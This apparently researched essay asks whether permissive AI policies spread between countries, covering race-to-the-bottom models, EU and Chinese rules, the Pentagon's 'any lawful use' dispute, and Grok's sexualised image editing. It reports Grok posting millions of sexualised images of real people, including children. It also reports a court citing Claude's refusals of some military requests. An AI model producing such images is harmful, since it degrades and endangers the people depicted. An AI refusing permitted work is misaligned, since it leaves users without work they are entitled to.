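Suppose governments A and B each choose between strict and permissive release rules. If B is strict, A gets 4 by being permissive and 3 by being strict. If B is permissive, A gets 2 by being permissive and 1 by being strict. A therefore does better with permissive rules whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both end up with 2, although each would have had 3 if both had stayed strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the same incentives explain a race to the bottom.

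Now suppose some of the harm from a permissive policy returns to the country that adopted it. Criminals might use its open-weight models against its own hospitals, for instance. If that harm costs a lone permissive country 2, its result falls from 4 to 2:

| | B is strict | B is permissive |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A is permissive** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

Mutual strictness is now stable, because a country that loosened its rules alone would see its payoff fall from 3 to 2. Any returning harm greater than 1 would make it stable. But mutual permissiveness is also stable, since a country that became strict alone would fall from 2 to 1.

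Each country's choice now depends on what it expects the other to do. If A thinks B will be strict with probability *q*, a strict policy gives A an average result of 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*. A permissive policy gives it 2 either way. Strictness is better only if *q* is above one half, so two governments that would both prefer strict rules can still fail to adopt them because neither trusts the other to do the same. Inspections or a treaty could help by making each more confident that the other will be strict.

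A government that considers only its own country's interests counts only the harm that occurs there. If all the damage happened abroad, like the killings in Dube and colleagues' study of American guns in Mexico, the first table would still apply. AI models may differ from guns because anyone in the releasing jurisdiction can use them too.

Governments can also revise their rules in response to one another. Even with the first set of numbers, a country that loosens its rules while the other stays strict gains 1 in that round, then loses 1 in every later round if the other becomes permissive permanently. The threat of that response can keep both countries strict if each values the next round at least half as much as the present one. The threat works less well when a single permissive round allows a developer to publish weights that nobody can recall.

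The example also assumes that both countries have something to gain from being permissive. Most countries have no frontier developer to protect, although some may hope to attract one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that developing economies will choose a regulatory model based more on the cost of adopting it than on the quality of the rights it offers. Light regulation may therefore spread to some countries because it is cheap to administer, even if they are not competing for business.

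### Mutually assured deregulation

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that governments have persuaded themselves to enter a race that makes all of them less safe. It uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that giving up safety oversight makes a country more secure overall by letting it develop AI faster, and it rejects all three assumptions behind that belief.

A country's lead must last long enough to be useful. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. AISI's later estimates of how soon open-weight models catch up also suggest that abilities spread quickly. A country could still keep its lead by continually renewing it, though, and even a few months may help its defenders. Rapid spread is also a problem for supporters of strict rules, because a rival may soon release whatever a strict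 country holds back.

For permissive rules to push other governments to loosen theirs, regulation must also slow developers down enough to matter. Abiri counters that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment. Much of the research he cites on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to frontier AI, where a developer delayed by a few months can fall behind the leaders.

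Finally, faster development must make the country safer overall. Abiri expects weaker oversight to bring more cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, easier access to biological weapons later, and eventually AI systems that people cannot control. Much of this harm would fall on the countries that deregulated, as in the second table.

If Abiri is right about the harm, governments have a selfish reason to stay strict together. He also concludes that the only way to win is not to play, but in the second table, a country that stays strict while its rival is permissive gets 1, when it would get 2 by being permissive too. Unilateral strictness would be better than joining the race only if strict rules brought benefits of their own or mutual permissiveness was very dangerous. If the result of mutual permissiveness fell from 2 to 0.5, for example, each country would do better by being strict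 whatever the other did.

Opponents of regulation reply that strict rules give rivals an advantage. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the United States should beat China by innovating faster instead of burdening developers with European-style rules. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. This argument is strongest against a rule that would stop a leading developer while a rival continued, because the strict country would lose influence over the technology and still face its risks. It is much weaker against a requirement to report incidents or spend a few weeks on testing, unless the delays add up.

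### China's rules of 2023

If permissive rules abroad lead governments to relax their own, one might expect officials to say so, and domestic causes should not fully explain the change. Neither test is conclusive, because officials can hide their reasons and companies lobbying at home often cite foreign competition.

China issued binding rules for generative AI services in July 2023. According to Abiri, an earlier draft included a blanket licensing requirement and a demand for truthful and accurate output that companies could not realistically meet. The final version dropped both but kept security assessments, algorithm filings and strict content rules. Reuters judged the final rules far less onerous than the draft and reported that Beijing wanted to support the industry. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri cites, argues that China's lenient approach may give its companies a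 short-term advantage over European and American ones.

Chinese leaders describe AI as a contest. In 2018 Xi Jinping called on the country to take the high ground in core AI technologies, and in 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations accused an unnamed developed country of seeking technological hegemony. Both were talking about foreign power, and neither gave lax foreign rules as a reason for changing China's own. The wish to build up a domestic industry could by itself explain China's softer rules. Stricter American rules might have strengthened that wish by giving Chinese companies a chance to overtake their American rivals.

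It is hard to tell how much lobbying by Chinese companies contributed. Abiri acknowledges that policymaking in Beijing is opaque, so scholars have to infer motives from public statements and successive drafts.

China's remaining checks on AI are still binding, even though the United States has no federal licensing system. This is evidence against a general race to the bottom, but it is weaker evidence about safety testing, because China's checks focus on content that its government has its own reasons to control.

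### The EU's postponement of high-risk duties

The EU provides a clearer case of loosening. Its AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, that were to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

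When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, Executive Vice President Henna Virkkunen said that companies needed standards and guidelines before the duties applied, and that the EU was not backing down (TRT World, *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*). Caroli (2026), who helped negotiate the original Act, confirms in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* that the standards were unfinished and that many people considered the original date unworkable. The EU would have had this problem even if every other country had strict AI rules.

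Foreign competition was also part of the case for the delay. Caroli places the delay within a wider effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, which drew on a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. Lancieri and colleagues say the report criticised the AI Act for holding back European companies in global competition. This comes closer to citing foreign permissiveness than anything Chinese officials said. But the concern was that Europe was falling behind, and permissive American rules are only one possible reason for that.

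According to TRT World, the US government had also raised concerns about the Act, and American and European companies had lobbied against it. Direct pressure from another government differs from regulatory competition because the EU might give in to it even if no European company was losing business to a less regulated rival.

*EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) cites an analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups critical of corporate lobbying. They found that 69% of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. These figures measure access to the Commission but not influence over its decisions. Lobbying and foreign competition could also have worked together, if companies persuaded officials by pointing to laxer rules elsewhere.

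The unfinished standards do not explain every feature of the delay. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026), the Commission wanted a conditional date, but Parliament and the Council replaced it with fixed ones. The duties will therefore not apply until those dates, even if the standards are ready sooner. A system already on the market by then does not have to comply unless someone significantly modifies it, so the delay could leave some systems permanently outside the law. But systems that public authorities are to use must comply by the end of 2030. Soares reports warnings that companies may rush risky systems to market to benefit from the exemption.

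The postponement is still weak evidence about frontier AI releases, because the high-risk duties mainly concern how organisations use AI. The EU did not postpone its safety duties for the most capable general-purpose models. The amending law also added the ban on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images. Caroli attributes the ban to the millions of sexual deepfakes users had made with Grok, xAI's chatbot.

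The EU therefore relaxed some rules and tightened others in the same law. Raposo, who thinks the AI Act regulates too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). In *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (2026), Stan reports that industry found the EU's wider deregulation too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far. Competition probably made a long delay easier to justify, but the EU would most likely have delayed the duties somewhat even without it.

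### New state laws in the United States

American states should be especially vulnerable to a race to the bottom, since a company can move from one to another without leaving the country. Arguments about competition helped block one early attempt at regulation in 2024, when California's governor vetoed a bill that would have imposed safeguards on the development of AI models. Lancieri and colleagues say technology companies had used the innovation race to pressure him.

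In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the race to China, but it did not become law. California and New York have passed binding frontier-safety laws although the federal government has none, the opposite of what would be expected in a simple race to the bottom.

Opponents of these laws talked more about China's progress than about its rules. China already had binding rules, so opponents could hardly claim that its developers were unregulated. Cruz mentioned European regulation only as an example to avoid. Stricter Chinese rules would probably not have ended the argument about China's progress unless they had also slowed Chinese developers.

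Domestic lobbying is easier to document. In submissions to the federal government in 2025, Google asked for a national law to override state rules on frontier models, according to Abiri. OpenAI argued that state rules could weaken the country's competitiveness and national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the government instead. Both proposals would have reduced the companies' compliance costs regardless of what other countries did.

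The new laws could still spread through the California effect. A developer that tests a model to comply with California's law doesn't need to repeat the tests for customers elsewhere, so people in other countries may also benefit from the testing. Siegmann and Anderljung suggested in 2022 that Californian AI rules might also influence federal ones, but so far the White House has opposed state AI laws.

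## Whether one country's permission gives others a justification

A country that permits a harmful use of AI can help it spread by making it seem legitimate, even if nobody uses that country's models and no government is competing for business. A government that had held back for fear of criticism can now point to a respected country that permits the same thing.

### Being justified and being accepted as justified

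A government is justified in doing something if there are good enough reasons for it. The action is accepted as justified if the people whose opposition could hurt the government, such as voters, courts, allies or trading partners, find its reasons good enough or at least stop objecting. These people may accept a bad argument or reject a good one.

If country A lets its police use AI to follow people across a city's cameras, the same tracking may become easier to defend in country B. Legitimation refers only to this change in acceptance. A's permission does not make the tracking right in B, whose residents have the same interest in privacy as before.

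Sometimes A's conduct gives B a new reason. If A has tracked people for years and independent auditors have found little abuse, B has evidence about the risk. If A deploys autonomous weapons near B's border, B may need new defences. But B would have the same evidence, or face the same threat, if A's police or army had acted without permission. Legitimation occurs only when the permission itself gives B a reason.

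### Five premises and the objections to them

The argument that permission in one country leads to harmful conduct in another has five premises:

1. Country A permits a use of AI.
2. Others read the permission as a judgement that the use is acceptable.
3. Country B faced a cost for lacking an accepted justification for the same use.
4. A's permission lowers that cost.
5. B then does something it would not otherwise have done.

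All five have to be true, so the argument is no more certain than its weakest premise.

It is often debatable whether A has permitted anything. A gap in the law may only mean that the legislature has not yet addressed the subject. Permission to release a general-purpose model also does not cover every use of it, since a country could let developers publish weights and still forbid its police to use them for surveillance. But governments sometimes decide explicitly to allow a use, for example by voting down a ban or signing a contract that permits it, and B can cite such a decision much more easily than a gap in the law. A permissive release policy is therefore a good precedent for another such policy, but a poor one for a particular use of a model.

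Others may also see A's permission as a result of lobbying or neglect. Even if they take it as approval, A may have approved the use only where a warrant is required and courts can hear complaints. But B can omit these conditions when it cites A, and many listeners will not know about them. Foreign diplomats are more likely to notice the omission than viewers of B's state television.

The third premise looks weakest for a government that controls its press and courts, because lacking a justification may do it little harm. Yet such governments may still want approval from abroad. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) argues that citizens judge their own government partly by what other countries say about it, so foreign disapproval can weaken it at home. The paper also suggests detecting the harm from lacking a justification by looking for governments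 that explain themselves. The United States gave reasons for keeping land mines in South Korea, which it would not have needed to do if there had been no norm against them. A government that hides a practice probably expects harm too.

A's example might make it harder, not easier, for B to adopt a similar policy. People in B may dislike A, or A's decision may provoke a campaign against both countries. But B does not have to convince everyone. It may be enough for A to stay out of a joint condemnation, or for one important trading partner to lose interest in objecting.

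Finally, B might have acted anyway. Let *b* be the benefit B's government expects from the use, *c* the ordinary cost of equipment and staff, and *L* the cost of lacking an accepted justification. The government goes ahead if *b* is greater than *c* + *L*. If A's permission reduces *L* by *d*, it changes the decision only when

*c* + *L* − *d* < *b* ≤ *c* + *L*.

Suppose three governments would each gain 4 after ordinary costs, and A's permission reduces *L* by 2 for any government whose *L* is at least 2. A government with an *L* of 1 goes ahead whatever A does. One with an *L* of 10 still holds back, because its *L* falls only to 8. Only the government with an *L* of 5 changes its decision, because its *L* falls to 3, below the gain of 4. If the argument is right, the effect should be greatest in countries whose leaders want the technology but worry somewhat about criticism. It should be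 small in settled autocracies and in countries with strong courts.

A defender of the argument can add that even a government that would have acted anyway might act sooner, more openly or on a larger scale once it has another country's example to cite. Each of these changes could add to the harm, although they are harder to measure than a new law.

### How a permission can serve as a precedent

The simplest way for one country's permission to give others a justification is through diplomacy. In 2015 President Barack Obama criticised a draft Chinese counter-terrorism law that would make technology companies help the authorities decrypt data. A spokeswoman for China's parliament replied that the American and British governments had also asked companies for their encryption methods. When the law passed that December, another Chinese official said its rule was basically the same as those of other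 major countries.

American practice reduced Obama's standing to demand that others stop, though it did not make his criticism false. A state that permits a practice at home can still argue that its own safeguards are better, but the other government can argue back just as forcefully. The permissive state may instead keep quiet to avoid embarrassment. Either way, critics of the practice lose a possible ally.

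The 2015 exchange is good evidence for the third premise, because Chinese officials evidently thought the law needed defending. It is much weaker evidence for the fifth. China had monitored the internet closely for years, and its government would probably have wanted these powers whatever Western countries did.

Legislatures also copy foreign laws. Copying saves drafting time, and a sponsor can tell colleagues that the text already works somewhere else. The danger is that a country can copy a clause without the institutions that limited its use. If country A lets police search a camera network with a judge's approval, the same clause restrains police much less in a country where judges do not refuse.

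Customary international law could also provide a justification, but more slowly. It consists of rules that states generally follow because they accept them as law, so one government's permission cannot create such a rule. Letting a private company publish a model is also doubtful as an example of the state practice needed to form a rule, because a government can do so for economic reasons without claiming any right under international law. Official uses, such as a military's deployment of autonomous weapons, would count for more, especially if the government defended them as lawful and other states did not protest.

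Even open violations do not always weaken a rule. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state confirms a rule when it breaks the rule but defends itself by claiming an exception to it. For example, a government that defends its surveillance as permitted because it is targeted concedes that untargeted surveillance is not permitted.

Strict rules can also serve as precedents. A government might cite another country's licensing of AI models while using its own licences to suppress political speech. A stricter policy in A would therefore remove an excuse for permissive releases elsewhere, but could supply one for censorship.

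### Norm cascades

Finnemore and Sikkink define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and describe a life cycle with three stages. First, campaigners persuade some governments to adopt a new norm. Once enough have, the norm reaches a tipping point and cascades, as other governments adopt it to gain legitimacy, to fit in or to be well thought of. Finally, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

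Women's suffrage followed this pattern. Twenty countries adopted it between 1848 and 1930, all under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. About 48 more followed in the next twenty years, some without any domestic pressure. Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that a tipping point rarely comes before a third of states have adopted a norm, but they acknowledge that nobody has a good theory of why it comes when it does.

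A "critical state" is one whose absence would compromise the norm's purpose. For a land-mine ban, these include states that produce land mines. France and Britain, both producers, backed the ban in mid-1997, shortly after the number of supporting states reached 60. By December, about 120 states supported it. The norm spread even though the United States refused to join.

Finnemore and Sikkink drew mainly on campaigns to get states to accept new obligations, whereas a permission doesn't require anyone to do anything. A permissive policy could fit their account in two ways. Officials could promote a rival norm, for instance that governments should use AI for anything their laws allow. Or a critical state could keep a restrictive norm from reaching the tipping point by withholding its support, which takes much less effort.

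The United States and China are the obvious critical states for norms about frontier AI. The land-mine case suggests that a norm could still spread if one of them refused to adopt it, but the norm would achieve less. A country that gives up land mines makes its own territory safer whatever the United States does, but restricting AI releases at home does not keep out a model whose weights an American or Chinese developer has published.

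Counting countries is also a poor way to tell whether a permissive norm has reached its tipping point. *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (Olvera, 2024) cites a 2019 index in which 56 of 176 countries (32%) used AI to keep cities "safe". That is close to the one-third threshold, but the index measures only what governments do. Finnemore and Sikkink distinguish behaviour from norms, because a government may use a technology that it and everyone else considers improper.

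### Policy diffusion

Policy diffusion is the process by which one government's choices influence another's. Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2017), in *Policy Diffusion*, distinguish three mechanisms. In learning, policymakers respond to a policy's success or failure elsewhere. In competition, they respond to governments they compete with for resources. In emulation, they respond to how appropriate a policy seems. Emulation is the closest to legitimation, though a government can emulate others without offering any justification.

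Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tried to separate such mechanisms by tracing three kinds of antismoking policy through the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They found evidence that cities learned from earlier adopters, competed with nearby cities, imitated larger ones and yielded to coercion by state governments. The effects of imitation did not last as long as the others.

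If countries behave like these cities, a permission in a large and prominent country should have its greatest influence soon after it is announced. This is only an analogy, because the cities shared a national legal system and a language, and their officials could easily consult one another. The cities were also adopting restrictions, not permissions.

Nobody could yet run a comparable study on frontier AI. Shipan and Volden had data on decisions by hundreds of governments over 25 years, while the relevant AI rules are few and recent. With so little data, several mechanisms can explain the same change. A country that loosens its military AI rules after the United States does so may want approval, fear an attack or hope to sell weapons.

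### Developers' rules on military use

Since 2024, American developers have relaxed their limits on military work. These changes are a useful test of whether one country's permission gives others a justification, because the companies publish their rules and usually give reasons.

OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. When the company removed those words, a spokesperson told The Intercept (2024) that nobody, including the military, could use its technology to develop weapons or injure people. The company wanted to pursue some national security work, such as a project with DARPA, a Pentagon research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. It said the old wording didn't make clear whether such work was allowed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* (2024). None of these reasons involves what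 other countries permit.

In November 2024, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors. That permission cannot explain ChatBIT, because the Chinese researchers had published their paper in June. There is no sign that they needed an American example, though earlier ones could have influenced them, since the US military had worked with commercial AI companies for years and OpenAI had dropped its ban on military use five months before the paper.

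In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Its executives wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They justified military work by citing competition with a rival, not by claiming that the rival's permission makes the work acceptable.

Anthropic also loosened its terms for national security users, but its contracts still ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion. These limits led to a dispute with the US government.

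### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. In it he told officials to use models without company policies that "may limit lawful military applications", and to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days. He described military AI as a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

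Anthropic refused the new term on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) supported lawful foreign intelligence work and partially autonomous weapons. He objected to mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values. He also objected to fully autonomous weapons because current models were too unreliable, but did not rule them out for the future.

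Fortune (2026) reported that President Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic. OpenAI then announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI listed three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It claimed the deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's.

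The contract may allow more than this list suggests. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* says the contract permits "all lawful purposes", and that the limit on autonomous weapons applies where law or policy requires human control. If so, the government could loosen that limit by changing its policy. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* calls OpenAI's claim about domestic surveillance misleading at best.

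OpenAI used a form of legitimation when it defended its agreement by comparing it with what other laboratories had accepted. It also said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. Precedents also encouraged restraint. Fortune (2026) reported that while Anthropic was resisting the Pentagon, more than 100 Google employees asked their company for similar limits on military use of its Gemini models.

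The main pressure on the companies, however, came from a customer that could end their contracts. In Shipan and Volden's terms, this looks more like coercion than imitation. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Anthropic's Claude was a supply chain risk, which allowed the department to exclude it from military contracts.

In August a federal judge in California ruled that designating Anthropic a supply chain risk was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But in September an appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's exclusion by two votes to one under a different statute, which it read as requiring no hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused some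 requests and accepted the Department of War's concern that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. That request was still pending on 20 November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely.

### What another government could take from the dispute

The first premise of the legitimation argument fits these events well. The Pentagon told companies to stop forbidding a use, which goes further than leaving it unregulated. A defence ministry elsewhere could cite both the strategy and the appeals court's decision when demanding that its own suppliers drop their limits. The court's reasoning would help it less than the result, because the judges decided whether the department could exclude a supplier, not whether autonomous weapons or mass surveillance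 are acceptable.

Other governments could also easily copy the phrase "any lawful use," but what it permits depends on each country's law. Amodei pointed out that even in the United States, the government can buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. In a country with no effective privacy law, the same phrase would permit nearly everything, and the government could still truthfully say that it had adopted the American standard.

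The disputed safeguards would not have protected people abroad from surveillance. Anthropic's prohibition covered "mass surveillance of Americans", and OpenAI's red line is about domestic surveillance. If developers in other countries did the same, each would protect its own citizens but not foreigners.

The later premises have much less support. No foreign official seems to have publicly cited the changes at OpenAI, Meta or Google, or the Pentagon's demand, as a reason to loosen military AI rules. Some may be doing so in private, and others may do so later, since the strategy is less than a year old. The known effects so far are on American companies.

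A government that followed the United States could also be trying to keep up militarily, which is a stronger motive than wanting an excuse. Hegseth promised to build on America's military lead over its adversaries. An adversary that believes him has a reason to speed up its own programme even if every country condemns his strategy. That reason would remain if the United States kept the same weapons programme but stopped defending it in public. A stricter American policy would reduce this harm only if it changed what the military built or what rivals believed it was building.

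### State surveillance

Surveillance technology is a better test than weapons because many governments buy it and they differ in how much they care about criticism. The best evidence for the opposing view also comes from surveillance.

Surveillance AI spreads for reasons that do not depend on whether democracies permit it. Olvera reports that countries are more likely to buy it after domestic unrest and when civil liberties have already declined. A government that has just faced mass protests has a strong motive to watch the protesters and does not need a democracy's example to think of doing so. China is the main supplier and exports disproportionately to autocracies, which have a higher demand for tools of control and closer trade links with Beijing. The political scientist Steven Feldstein, whom Olvera interviewed, describes "autocratic learning", in which such governments develop and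 share methods of suppressing discontent.

The same research does not rule out that foreign examples help governments justify repression. The economist Martin Beraja told Olvera that autocracies with better surveillance may look less violent, because they can deter unrest before it happens. If they value that appearance, open repression probably does harm them somewhat. They could reduce that harm by citing foreign examples, but surveillance already reduces it by making repression less visible.

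Beraja's data also show that mature democracies did not become less democratic after importing surveillance AI, even from China, but weak democracies did, whether the supplier was Chinese or American. This fits the prediction that the governments in between are most open to influence, but does not confirm it, because the data cover equipment purchases and not justifications. Olvera adds that it is unclear whether the technology speeds up the decline of democracy or leaders buy it because democracy is already declining.

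If American approval made surveillance seem especially respectable, one might expect weak democracies to decline more after buying from the United States than after buying from China. The reported pattern shows no sign of this, but the test is crude because a leader can buy Chinese cameras and still defend them by pointing to similar ones in London or New York.

### Separating a pretext from a cause

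A foreign example can affect policy even if the official who cites it doesn't believe that it justifies anything. If an insincere argument persuades a court to approve a surveillance law that it would otherwise have struck down, the foreign example helped cause the surveillance. The example made no difference if nobody with power over the government cared about the argument.

The audience's reaction therefore matters more to investigators than the official's sincerity. The table compares what they might find if a foreign permission mattered and if it did not.

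| Evidence | The permission made a difference | The permission was only decoration |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The government had shelved the plan and revived it after the permission | The government had already paid for the system or begun using it |
| Internal records | Officials discuss how the example will help with courts, allies or voters | Press officers add the example after ministers have decided |
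| Reactions | Critics who had threatened sanctions or lawsuits drop them and mention the example | The same critics object as before, or there were none to begin with |
| Differences between countries | Governments that depend on foreign approval change course, and others do not | Governments adopt the practice at the same rate however much they need approval |
| Reversal | The government retreats when the permissive country tightens its rules | It carries on and finds another excuse |

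None of these kinds of evidence is conclusive alone. A government may revive a plan after both a riot and another country's permission, so the timing doesn't show which one prompted it. A government that has built a surveillance system will rarely dismantle it because the foreign example it cited most no longer exists, so keeping the system doesn't show that the example had no influence. Internal records are the most direct evidence, but they usually become public late, and rarely from the governments that matter most.

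By these standards, Western precedent seems to have made little difference to China's counter-terrorism law. Chinese officials cited Western practice only after the law had been drafted and Obama had criticised the draft. Showing otherwise would require evidence that another government had planned to punish China for the law and dropped the plan because of the comparison.

The Pentagon's strategy could provide a better test in a few years. Researchers could list the governments that were already debating limits on military AI in January 2026. They could then compare those that rely heavily on American approval with those that do not, before and after that date, much as Dube and colleagues compared Mexican towns near different US states. The comparison would be seriously flawed, because the countries that rely most on American approval also buy American weapons and train with American forces,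 so Washington may simply have asked them to change their rules.

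## Whether harmful uses come to seem ordinary

A harmful use of AI can also spread by coming to seem ordinary, without any government having to justify it. The best-documented test case began in the last days of 2025, when the American chatbot Grok started posting large numbers of sexualised pictures of real people on the social network X.

### What people do and what they approve of

Psychologists distinguish between descriptive norms, which are beliefs about what other people do, and injunctive norms, which are beliefs about what other people approve of. Robert Cialdini and colleagues drew this distinction in 1990 and later tested it in Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where visitors were stealing fossilised wood. They put up two signs expressing disapproval of theft. On the first, they complained that many past visitors had taken wood, so people who read it also learned that theft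 was common. On the second, they only asked people not to take any. Visitors stole about 8% of the marked pieces near the first sign and under 2% near the second.

A visible, easy tool can have the same effect as the first sign. Suppose 1,000 people use a social network and 20 of them use AI to undress a stranger in a photograph. The other 980 see the pictures, but they don't see how many people never considered making one. They may conclude that the practice is common while still believing that most people would condemn it. If the tool is free and works in seconds, someone who disapproves only mildly may try it too.

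Users who see many harmful AI-generated pictures and hear no objections may assume that others approve of them. Loud complaints from victims and ministers may convince users that others disapprove, even when the pictures are common. The number of pictures alone is therefore weak evidence of whether people have come to accept them.

### The threshold model

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how a small difference between two groups can decide whether a practice spreads. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be taking part before that person joins. Someone with a threshold of 0 will start alone.

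In a group of 100 people whose thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number, the person with a threshold of 0 starts. That is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join, those two are enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

If the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, the first person still starts, but nobody else is willing to join after seeing only one participant. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. A survey of attitudes would show almost no difference between the two groups, even though everyone takes part in the first and only one person does in the second.

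Let *F*(*r*) be the number of people with a threshold of *r* or less. If *r* people are taking part now, *F*(*r*) will take part next, and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the first group, *F*(0) = 1, *F*(1) = 2 and so on up to *F*(99) = 100. In the second, *F*(0) = 1 and *F*(1) is also 1.

The influence of one permissive actor therefore depends on everyone else's thresholds. If the person with a threshold of 0 had held back, participation would have fallen from 100 to none in the first group, but only from one to none in the second. In a third group, three people have a threshold of 0 and there is one person at each threshold from 2 to 98. All 100 join, and if one of the three holds back, the other 99 still join.

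The actors can be users, developers or governments. If one developer offers a harmful feature first, the whole industry might follow, no one might follow, or the move might make no difference because others were about to offer the feature anyway. Observers usually can't tell which will happen because they don't know the thresholds. The simple model also leaves out people who resist more strongly as a practice spreads, who were important in the Grok case.

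### Grok's image editing

Grok is a hosted model made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned X. In August 2025 xAI added a "Spicy Mode" intended for sexual content, according to TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands AI undressing deepfakes every hour*. In late December it let X users alter any picture on the platform. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* dates the launch to 29 December, while an AFP report in Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni* puts it just before Christmas. Users could reply to someone's photograph with an instruction, and Grok's account posted the result publicly.

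Musk promoted the feature on 31 December by sharing a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many. Musk's example probably contributed to the increase, but the feature was also new, and many users may simply have learned from his posts that it existed.

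Many requests were meant to humiliate. The Guardian reported that users coached one another on how to word their prompts and asked Grok to undress women who had posted pictures of themselves. Other people treated the feature as a joke. TechSpot reproduced a post that contrasted the flying cars people once expected by 2026 with a request to put a man in a bikini.

Tools for undressing people in photographs were already popular. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) identified 181 websites that could do this, which together had more than 40 million unique visitors a month. People generally use those sites in private, whereas Grok showed the requests and the results to other users, often directly under the victim's own post. Grok may therefore have changed how common the practice seemed more than how many people could do it.

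X also benefited from the attention. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, said on 6 January that four days of heavy traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, but he did not mention the images. A competitor might have seen a commercial reason to copy the feature, even if its managers thought the images were wrong.

### Counting the images

Outside researchers had to estimate the number of sexualised images from posts they could collect, which was harder than it should have been. AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* notes that the European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for offences that included failing to give researchers access to public data.

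Conger and colleagues analysed 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January with two AI models, one to find images containing women and the other to classify whether they were sexual. People then checked a selection. The journalists conservatively estimated that 41% of all the images posted over the nine days, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images posted between 29 December and 8 January. It classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised, which implies a total of about 3 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center's figure is higher partly because it included men and children. It also counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear.

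The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Sampling error would change the 65% figure by less than one percentage point, so the classification rules are a larger source of uncertainty for that figure.

Two smaller counts give similar results. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 53% of more than 20,000 images showed people in minimal clothing. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 images an hour over one day that were sexually suggestive or showed people undressed. At that rate, Grok would produce about 1.4 million in nine days.

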